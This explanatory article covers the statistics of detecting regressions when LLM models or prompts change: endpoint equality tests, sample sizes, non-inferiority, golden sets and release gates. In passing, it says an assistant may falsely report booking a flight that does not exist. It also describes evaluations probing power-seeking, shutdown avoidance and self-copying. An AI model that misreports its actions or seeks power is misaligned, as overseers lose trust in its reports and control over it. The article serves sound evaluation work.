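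The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether code from CodeLlama and its fine-tuned version was correct. It identified only 40% of the incorrect programs. Its judgments implied that fine-tuning had made CodeLlama 3 points worse, but the unit tests showed a 2-point improvement.

The researchers queried the GPT models in January 2025, and the open models are smaller and older still, so the figures are no guide to the regressions a team should expect from a 2026 release. Yu and colleagues, who tested models dating up to September 2026, found that newer versions can still do worse with an unchanged prompt, though on grading passages rather than writing code.

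### The 2023 studies of hosted models

Researchers have studied providers' unannounced updates since at least 2023. That year, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially over several months, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026).

One of the changes was in how the models formatted the code they wrote. If a new version puts the same program inside formatting marks, a test that runs the whole reply as code fails, although a person could copy the program out and use it. Critics objected that tests affected by such changes measured format rather than ability. They are right that this failure doesn't show a loss of ability, but a product that runs the reply automatically has still stopped working. The team can fix it with a few lines of code that strip the marks, and doesn't need a better model.

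Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five GPT-3.5 models with four prompts for detecting toxic comments. They treated every pair of models as a possible update, and 55% of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task. From the March to the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two solved examples. Developers who requested the model by its general name received this update without notice.

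An objection similar to the one about format applies here, because a fall in accuracy on this set may mean that the new model applies the word "toxic" more broadly, not that it understands comments less well. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model with any prompt. With the simple instruction, the March version made 233 errors, and at least 192 of them must have been harmless comments that it labeled toxic. The researchers say another measure, which gives more weight to the toxic comments, showed similar results.

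### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is the network address at which a provider makes a model available. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two endpoints, or one endpoint at two dates, serve the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, which is a test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint, and collects several replies to each prompt from both.

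The test measures the similarity of two replies to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If the trusted copy and the endpoint run the same model, a reply from one should on average be as similar to the other's replies as to those from its own source. The distance between the two sets of replies is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose the trusted copy's replies match each other at 12 positions on average, the endpoint's match each other at 14, and replies from different sets match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8, whereas identical models would give about zero. To judge whether 8 is large, the tester can pool the replies, divide them at random into two new sets many times, and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test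 reports a difference, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest rounding. It almost always detected the substitution of a different model, but its power was only about 75% for pairs within the Llama family.

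Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, which was one of the nine providers tested and passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose his role and say the company had no part in the research.

A difference in distribution isn't necessarily a regression. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs were far apart because both endpoints were nearly always wrong, in different ways. The test is also of little use for judging a change the team made itself, since the team already knows the two versions differ.

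The choice of test also depends on whether the tester can get a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) ranks one reply from the endpoint among about 100 from a local copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test requires the model's probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose weights are secret. Gao and colleagues' test needs only text, so a customer can use replies saved earlier from the same endpoint as the trusted set.

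Other methods are inexpensive to run repeatedly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model can reverse the choice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested the probabilities of a single token from 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. The changes remain unconfirmed because two of the providers the researchers asked about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not share details.

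A team planning a model upgrade will find such a check most useful on the old model. If the endpoint has changed since the last test run, the stored scores no longer describe the model customers are using, and the team has to rerun the old-model half of the two-by-two design before comparing anything with it.

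## How many trials it takes to detect a change

A team that tests an old and a new model, each with an old and a new prompt, gets four scores and has to decide which differences between them are real and which are due to chance. Chance differences tend to be smaller when each score is based on more trials, where a trial is one input run once and graded pass or fail. The team can therefore work out, before running any trials, how small a change the test could detect.

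### Comparing two pass rates

Suppose a product passes each trial independently with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of one result is p(1 − p). The pass rate over n trials is the average of n such results, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. If the two versions run on separate trials, the variance of the difference between their pass rates is the sum of the two variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference.

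A common rule raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because an unchanged product goes beyond that line, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one falls short of the line half the time, so the power is 50%. To get 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors past the line, since chance pulls an estimate down by more than that only 20% of the time. The true difference must then equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of trials per version:

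n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To estimate how many trials each version needs, the team adds the variances of a single trial under the two versions, divides by the square of the difference it wants to detect, and multiplies by 7.84. For a pass rate that falls from 95% to 90%, the variances are 0.0475 and 0.09, which sum to 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 430 trials per version.

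Because the formula squares the difference, small drops take many trials to detect. Anthropic didn't publish the scores behind the 3% drop it found in Claude Code. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop would take about 2,900 trials per version. With one answer to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a team starting from a score of 80% has 80% power to detect only drops of about 13.5 points or more.

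A team that only cares whether the product got worse can replace 1.96 with 1.645, which cuts the number of trials by about a fifth. Checking many things at once requires more trials, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) uses 2.77 in place of 1.96 to allow for nine comparisons. That raises the number of trials by about two-thirds, to around 720 per version for the fall from 95% to 90%.

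### Counting failures instead of trials

The same formula applies to rare behaviors if p is the rate of the bad behavior. The table shows how many trials it takes to detect a doubling of that rate.

| Rate under the old version | Rate under the new version | Trials per version | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 23 and 47 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 24 and 47 |

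The number of trials grows more than five-thousandfold, but the expected number of failures hardly changes. When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the formula for a doubling simplifies to about 23.5/p trials. A team that wants to detect a doubling therefore has to run the old version enough times to expect about two dozen failures.

Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, prove a related result for tests of whether a feature is associated with a rare event. When they held the number of rare events at 100 and raised the total sample from 200 to 2,000 by adding ordinary cases, the power leveled off well below 100%. Similarly, more passing replies won't much help a team test whether its failures cluster in one language or one kind of question. Huang and colleagues get nearly the same power from a small subset of the ordinary cases. That saves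 computing time in the analysis, but the team still has to generate all the replies to find the failures.

Replaying stored conversations also takes a large sample to detect rare behaviors. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a replay of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing it.

### When no trial fails

Sometimes the team only needs to know that a failure rate is low, whatever it was before. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a run with no failures. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so this rate is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. No failures in 50 trials gives an upper bound of about 6%, and no failures in 3,000 gives about 0.1%.

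Bounding a failure rate takes far fewer trials than detecting a change in it. About 3,000 trials without a failure bound the rate below 0.1%, while detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 23,500 trials of each version. However, the bound doesn't show whether the rate has changed. The rate could have risen fiftyfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, and still be below 0.1%.

A team planning to claim such a bound should also calculate how likely it is to see no failures. If the true rate is 0.05%, half of what the team wants to rule out, 3,000 trials will produce no failures only 22% of the time. One failure raises the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the team then needs roughly 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

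### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose a team runs 50 inputs on each version and gets 47 passes from the old one and 46 from the new. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show that the versions perform equally. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 8. If the pass rate really fell from 95% to 90%, a test this small would find a significant difference only about 16% of the time. A team that releases whenever it finds no significant difference would therefore release that regression about 84% of the time, and testing fewer inputs would make release even more likely.

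A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least a set margin, and the team releases it only if the data rule that out. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares this rule with "release unless harm is significant" for a new model that is actually 20 points worse, with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The non-inferiority rule releases the model less than 0.1% of the time, while the other rule releases it 56% of the time.

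The formula for a non-inferiority test is nearly the same. The constant is (1.645 + 0.84)², about 6.18, because only one direction matters, and the denominator is (margin − true drop)². If both versions really pass 95% of the time, a 2-point margin takes about 1,470 trials per version and a 1-point margin about 5,900. If the new version is 1 point worse, showing that it is within 2 points takes about 6,400 per version. A non-inferiority test therefore needs the most trials when the new version has lost some quality but is still within the margin, which is the trade a team would want to make for speed or cost.

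Zhang and colleagues also simulated a release with 32 slices of 512 examples each. The new version lost 2.2 points on one slice, against a tolerance of 2, and gained 8 on each of the others. The rule that allows a release unless harm is statistically significant released this version in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. The loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 points, which no feasible test would have detected, so the contrast is not very alarming. The bigger problem is that the first rule becomes more lenient as the team adds slices, because correcting for more comparisons makes harm harder to declare. The non-inferiority rule doesn't need this correction, because every slice has to pass and the harmed slice has at most a 5% chance of passing.

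Requiring a new version to pass every slice also causes good versions to fail. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time because there were too few examples. When they tried 100 harmful candidates on the same test data, the chance of approving at least one was 97.5%, versus 3.0% after correcting for the number of candidates. Trying prompt after prompt against one test set until something passes is much the same as testing many candidates without that correction.

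Borderline results are common. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether coding models stored at lower numerical precision score within 3 points of the most precise versions on 542 tasks, a margin of about 16 tasks. One model size passed easily. Two others had adjusted p-values of 0.051, just over the usual 0.05 limit, so the study couldn't certify them even though it hadn't shown any harm. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out rules for auditing published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. It calculates how many test items each claim needed, using the claim's own margin or 2 points if none is stated, and labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the test used fewer. A claim with this label may well be true, because the label describes only the evidence.

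To keep trivial losses from triggering alarms, *AgentAssay* reports a regression only when the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team sets in advance. If the true drop is exactly the minimum, chance makes the observed drop smaller than that about half the time, so the power stays near 50% however many trials the team runs. To catch 5-point drops reliably, the team would have to set the minimum well below 5 points. Even then, a test with too few trials reports no regression in most cases.

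### Running both versions on the same inputs

The formula for two pass rates assumes that the versions run on separate inputs. In offline tests, a team can run both versions on the same inputs, which usually reduces the number of trials needed because some inputs are hard for any version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two versions succeed and fail together. An analysis that ignores the pairing omits the covariance term and overstates the uncertainty.

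For pass-or-fail results, the number of inputs needed is roughly 7.84 × (d − D²)/D², where d is the share of inputs on which exactly one version passes and D is the drop in the pass rate. For the fall from 95% to 90%, d is 14% if the two versions' failures are unrelated, and the formula gives the same 430 as before. If d is 8%, it gives about 240. If the new version fails on everything the old one failed on, plus another 5% of inputs, d is 5% and the formula gives about 150, although an exact test would need slightly more because only seven or eight results would change.

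The standard test for such data, McNemar's, uses only the inputs on which the versions disagree. Suppose that on 200 inputs the old version fails 10 and the new one fails 20, with 8 inputs failing on both. Then 12 inputs went from pass to fail and 2 went from fail to pass. If nothing had changed, each of these 14 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would happen about 1.3% of the time. A test that treated the two sets of results as unrelated would give 5.8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the change would be missed.

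Pairing works only if both versions get the same input. In one of Jarmak's experiments, the model saw an altered code repository in one arm and the original in the other. The tasks had the same names but different inputs, so she treated the pairing as invalid.

### Repeating each input

Running an input several times averages out the variation between runs, which can be large. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in which the pass rate of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained even when the model always picked the most likely token. In her own evaluation, one configuration led another by 0.054 on five tasks, mostly because of one task. After three runs of each configuration, the gap was 0.0035 and the difference on that task had disappeared.

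In a worked example that Jarmak takes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling more answers per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5% without any new questions. But repeated sampling reduces only the variation between runs. The effect of a prompt change can also vary between inputs, since it may help on some and hurt on others. Once the run-to-run noise is small, only more inputs make the estimate of the average effect more precise.

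Repeated trials of the same input add less information the more their results are correlated. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in a group and r is the correlation between them. Suppose a team runs 50 inputs ten times each and the correlation between repeats is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 500 trials estimate one version's pass rate about as precisely as 91 separate inputs run once each. The same correction applies to test sets with many paraphrases of the same few questions.

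A team that only wants to know whether behavior changed on its golden set can ignore this limit, since it isn't generalizing to other inputs. Ten runs of each input are then enough, but they won't show how the product behaves on the questions customers ask.

### What eight safety test suites can detect

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Kaur applied these calculations to eight sets of prompts that developers use to check whether models produce harmful output. She calculated how often each set would detect that a new model had cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test. The power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. The formula above gives the same two figures with a few more decimal places in the constants.

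The table compares Kaur's simulated power for four of the suites with the power that the formula implies.

| Suite | Prompts | Kaur's simulation, one-sided | Formula, one-sided | Formula, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% | 9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% | 15% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% | 47% |

The formula is slightly too optimistic for the small suites, where a 1% rate means only two to five harmful replies. The figures are otherwise sound. Kaur assumed the harm rates and ran no models, so the figures depend only on the sample sizes. She acknowledges that some of the comparisons are strained. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless questions that measure over-refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam, so a "1% harm rate" doesn't mean the same thing on each.

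Kaur's second result concerns clean runs, meaning runs with no harmful output. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate has a 0.54% chance of a clean run, and a model with a 0.5% rate has a 7.4% chance. A clean run is therefore about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which makes it strong evidence for that rate over the higher one. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, a ratio of only 1.3, so a clean run is almost no evidence for either rate over the other.

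A suite needs about 2 × ln(F)/p prompts for a clean sheet, meaning no occurrences of the behavior, to favor the halved rate over the higher rate p by a factor of F. With 520 prompts, a clean sheet can favor the halved rate tenfold only if p is above roughly 0.9%, and twofold only if p is above 0.27%. If p is 1 in 100,000, a tenfold factor takes about 460,000 prompts. Kaur assumes that 100,000 prompts is the most that is feasible and concludes that below about 1.4 in 100,000, no clean sheet could shift the odds even by a factor of two. A large provider could probably run more prompts, but its grader would also have to be accurate enough. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 replies, a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 produces about 100 false flags for each real occurrence.

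She also compares a clean sheet with a single harmful reply. On 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, and above that the clean sheet is stronger. This is correct but easy to misread. Above 0.27%, one harmful reply in 520 is itself evidence for the *lower* rate, because a model at the higher rate would usually have produced more. At a 1% rate, both results therefore favor the safer model. A clean sheet is also unlikely at that rate, since even the model with the halved rate gets one only 7% of the time.

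Kaur suggests getting evidence about rare behavior with fewer trials by using tests that better separate good versions from bad ones. Suppose a procedure draws out the harmful behavior from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One attempt that fails to draw it out provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do at a 0.1% harm rate. For a prompt change, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 23,500 trials per version, but if a team can collect inputs on which the behavior occurs 10% of the time, detecting a rise to 20% takes only about 200. The team then knows the effect on those inputs but has to guess how common they are in real use.

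### Forecasting rare behavior from the riskiest inputs

A test can also get more information from each input by estimating how likely the model is to fail on it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but a test that asks it once will almost certainly record a refusal. The paper estimates this probability either by sampling many replies or by computing the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer.

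Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the top end of this plot is close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

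Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, and on a straight-line fit each further tenfold step also multiplies it by 0.75. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries should therefore reach 10 to the power −2.25, or about 0.6%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 2%. From 1,000 queries, a team could predict that a release to 100,000 will probably include one to which the model gives the harmful answer about one time in fifty.

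Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

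Another experiment is closer to the problem of changing a system prompt. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different fields with different personalities, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the small sample had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

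The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. That assumption fails if users start asking different things or attackers adapt to the model. The ten highest scores also depend heavily on which queries are sampled. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for releases that receive millions or billions of queries, but they tested it only up to a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation used.

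They forecast the behavior of one model at a time and did not compare versions. Their errors were too large for two separate forecasts to reveal that a rare behavior had doubled. Errors might partly cancel if both versions ran on the same queries, but that would need testing. A large shift, such as the riskiest queries going from one harmful reply in a million to one in a hundred, would be easier to detect. Forecasting also saves less than it appears to when elicitation probabilities can only be estimated by sampling, since 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries is already 100,000 replies.

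### Sampling rare replies on purpose

Rare-event sampling aims to reduce the number of replies needed to study rare behavior. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with one reply, cuts it off at some point and lets the model write a new ending. The program then keeps or discards the new version by a rule that favors replies closer to the behavior of interest, and repeats the process hundreds of thousands of times while gradually strengthening that preference. The resulting collection has far too many unusual replies, but the program can correct for this by weighting each reply according to how strongly the rule favored it. If the rule made a certain kind of reply 1,000 times more common than normal, each such reply counts as a thousandth of one.

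A test of this method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, measured how often the model writes text that is hard to read. Direct sampling produced about four million stories, almost none of them at the extremes of readability. Biased sampling with the same number of tokens, about 400 million, gave estimates for stories orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could measure. The hardest "stories" were mostly one syllable repeated, to which the model nonetheless assigned fairly high probability.

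These estimates are for a handful of prompts to a toy model, and some of the most extreme changed considerably when the program ran longer. Dorman and colleagues suggest using their method to measure the elicitation probabilities of a few queries precisely, then using the method of Jones and colleagues to extend those measurements to many queries. The harder problem for a release test is that the program needs a measure that rises gradually as a reply approaches the bad behavior. Readability changes by degrees, but a reply either reveals a customer's address or it doesn't. For behaviors like revealing an address, a team would first have to build a score for near misses, and the estimate would be efficient only if that score tracked the real behavior well.

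## Golden sets: what passing shows, and how they go out of date

Few teams can run thousands of trials after every prompt edit, so most rely on a golden set of 50 to 200 cases. A set that size is too small to detect a modest drop in quality, but it can check that particular behaviors still work. Each case records a behavior the team wants, such as giving the correct refund amount or refusing to reveal another customer's address. A pass shows that the new version still behaves this way on that input. How well the result generalizes to other inputs depends on how the team chose the case, and an older case may be less representative of what users ask today.

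### Choosing the cases

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in the team's bug tracker and support queue. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends also covering the product's main uses, roughly in proportion to how often people ask for them. For a shop's assistant, 40% of the cases might be about orders, 25% about returns and 5% off topic. The paper also recommends hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble an ordinary case but need a different answer. For example, "How do I return a damaged item?" and "How do I return an item I changed my mind about?" share most of their words but fall under different policies.

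A set also needs cases where the product should not do something. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If it had included only the first kind, a prompt that made the model search for everything would have scored perfectly.

The cases in a golden set are not a random sample of what users ask. If a version passes 100 of 100 randomly chosen inputs, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3%. The rule doesn't apply to a golden set, because many of the cases are old failures and the team has already changed the product until it passed them.

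Golden sets usually have 50 to 200 cases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* says this is few enough to run on every change and enough to detect regressions "with statistical confidence". But the same paper estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 400 to 600 cases per version, which is enough only for products that pass nearly always. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090. Anthropic defends small sets, arguing that early changes to a product tend to have large effects. With 50 cases, a team has 80% power to detect a fall from 80% to about 55%.

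The better reasons for keeping the set small are practical. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* found that each additional case added about six seconds to a marketing assistant's test run, so 1,000 cases would take more than an hour and a half. Someone also has to write each case, keep its answer current, and read the output when it fails.

### Grading a case

Anthropic recommends exact and property checks in ordinary code wherever they are enough, model judges where they aren't, and people to check the judges.

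For products that take actions, the grader should check the result, not the product's account of it. An assistant may report that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because models often find valid routes that the testers didn't expect. Some steps are still mandatory, however. Anthropic's sample refund test, for example, fails an assistant that issues a refund without verifying the customer's identity.

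According to Anthropic, a case is well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. The team should also store a reference solution, an output known to pass, to prove the case is solvable. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, found that some tasks asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checked one particular location. If a strong model fails a case 100 times out of 100, the case is more likely to be at fault than the model.

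### Known behavior and ability

Anthropic separates regression tests, which cover what a product already does, from ability tests, which cover what it can barely do. Regression tests should pass nearly 100% of the time, so any drop signals a problem. Ability tests should start with a low pass rate, which leaves room to measure improvement. Once the product reliably passes an ability test, the team can move that test to the regression set. The video-editing company Descript, for example, runs separate suites for quality and for regressions.

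Putting easy and hard tests in one average makes regressions harder to detect, because random variation in the hard tests can hide a drop in the easy ones. Results vary most when the pass rate is near 50%. By the formula for comparing two pass rates, detecting a fall from 98% to 93% takes about 270 trials per version, while detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560.

### Cases that usually pass

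False alarms become more common as a regression set grows. If each of 100 cases passes 98% of the time, an unchanged product passes all of them in only 13% of runs. The table compares four rules for deciding when to raise an alarm. The last two columns assume that a change has damaged a single case.

| Alarm rule | Replies per test | Alarm if nothing changed | Alarm if one case now always fails | Alarm if one case now fails half the time |
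|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure in one run | 100 | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| More than 4 failures in one run | 100 | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Run every case 5 times; any case fails 3 or more | 500 | 0.8% | 100% | 50% |
| Run once, then run failed cases 4 more times; any case fails 3 of its 5 | about 108 | 0.5% | 100% | 34% |

Allowing a few failures across the whole set fixes the false alarms but nearly always misses a single broken behavior, because one more failure looks like ordinary noise. Rules applied to each case separately do much better. Rerunning only the failures takes only slightly more compute than a single run, but a case that fails about half the time can pass the first run and go undetected.

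These figures assume that every case is equally reliable. If instead 90 cases always passed and 10 passed only 80% of the time, the average would still be 98%, but running every case five times would raise a false alarm in about 45% of tests, up from 0.8%. A team therefore needs to know the old version's pass rate on each case, and then either rewrite the unreliable cases or give them a separate rule.

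The right rule also depends on what users need. Anthropic uses pass^k for the probability that a product succeeds on all of k attempts. With a 75% success rate, the chance of three successes in a row is about 42%. That figure matters to customers who expect the same service every time, while a programmer who can discard bad attempts may need only one of the three to work.

### An edit that helped one task and hurt another

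*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested the kind of prompt edit that people expect to be harmless. It used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three suites of 30 cases. One suite asked for data in strict JSON, another for answers that cite supplied documents, and the third for replies that follow instructions such as a word limit. A case passed only if the reply met every automatic check.

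The study compared a short baseline prompt for each task with three variants: one added generic rules to the user's message, one substituted a fuller system prompt, and one added general guidance that explicitly preserved the task's required format. The table shows how many cases passed.

| Model and suite | Baseline | Generic rules | Fuller system prompt | Guidance preserving the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
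| Llama 3, data extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Llama 3, all 90 cases | 39 | 44 | 68 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5, data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5, all 90 cases | 50 | 48 | 65 | 69 |

Generic rules lowered Qwen's total by only two cases, but it gained 18 in data extraction and lost 17 in cited answers. The fuller system prompt raised the total by 15 but lost 10 cases in cited answers, so a team that checked only the total would have released it.

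The large gains in extraction reflect a weak baseline more than the strength of the new prompts. With the short prompt, the models often surrounded the data with explanations or formatting marks, which the strict check rejected. The check on cited answers was also crude. It looked for citation marks and expected words but did not test whether the source supported the claim. Each case ran once, and many were variations on the same templates, so the 30 cases provide less information than 30 unrelated ones would. Llama's loss of three cited answers could easily be chance, but Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to explain that way.

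### Reading the results by slice

Results by slice also reveal such losses in larger tests. *CASPER* used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. It counted how many of a coding program's fixes passed the projects' tests before and after four changes, then looked at slices of 5 to 19 problems.

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
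| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt edit | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt edit | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The first prompt edit mostly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the submission command. The second let the model issue commands through a standard tool interface instead of a strict text format. This change raised the share of problems solved by almost 25 percentage points, but a fifth of the slices got worse.

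*CASPER* forms its slices from the old version's logs. From each log it computes measures of how the model worked, such as how it moved between reading, editing and testing. It then searches for groups of problems that are similar on these measures and that the old version either mostly solved or mostly failed. On average, 97% to 98% of the problems in a slice had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. This advantage is unsurprising, because the search selects for consistent results and the clustering methods don't.

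Choosing slices by their old results also creates apparent regressions. If the old version solved everything in a slice, the slice can only stay the same or get worse, and *CASPER* counts any increase in failures as a regression. Suppose a slice has eight problems, each of which the product solves 95% of the time, and it solved all eight in the first run. A second run of the same version would fail at least one of them 34% of the time. Some of the slices in the table would probably have gotten worse even if the version hadn't changed. The study set the models to pick their most likely tokens, which reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

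The tool is also meant to save computing time. It runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and uses the results to rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. Averaged over how far down the list a tester gets, this ranking found worsened slices 8% to 49% more efficiently than a random order did. With four problems per slice, the gain was 37% to 46%, but this required running 208 to 240 of the 500 problems. A random order is also a weak baseline because it ignores the results of those runs. Sorting the slices by their observed failures would be a fairer comparison.

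A team can instead define slices by hand, by topic, language or customer type, which makes a drop in any one easy to interpret. Either way, a small slice can reveal only large changes. Ten cases run once give 80% power to detect a fall in pass rate from 95% to about half, so an important slice needs more cases or repeated runs.

### A release gate over four weeks

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes an automatic release gate for the same marketing assistant, which was still in internal use. Each version had to complete at least 80% of its tasks, keep track of the conversation in 90% of research tests, pass 95% of safety tests, and cite evidence in 80% of the answers that needed it. At least 95% of replies also had to arrive within 15 seconds. The gate held any version that missed a target for human review, and rejected outright any that fell below 70% of a target.

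Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate ran 38 times. It rejected the versions in the first two runs and approved the other 36. Both rejected versions completed 100% of their tasks but cited evidence in only 50% of the answers that needed it. Without the evidence check, the gate would have approved both, and ordinary software tests had not found the problem. This is a good reason to check several properties separately.

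The study is weaker evidence that the gate catches serious regressions. The gate's own rule classed the two failures as severe, and no independent measure of harm confirmed this. Evidence coverage may also have depended on very few cases. Its only values across the 38 runs were 50%, 86%, 90% and 100%, as one would expect if about ten answers or fewer counted toward it.

The other targets were too lenient to test much. Between runs 26 and 27, the number of failed cases rose from 3 to 9 out of 106, and the gate approved both versions because even the later pass rate, 91.5%, was above the 80% target. That rise could be chance, but a gate with a fixed target would approve it even if it were real. A rule that compared each version with the last one would have prompted somebody to investigate.

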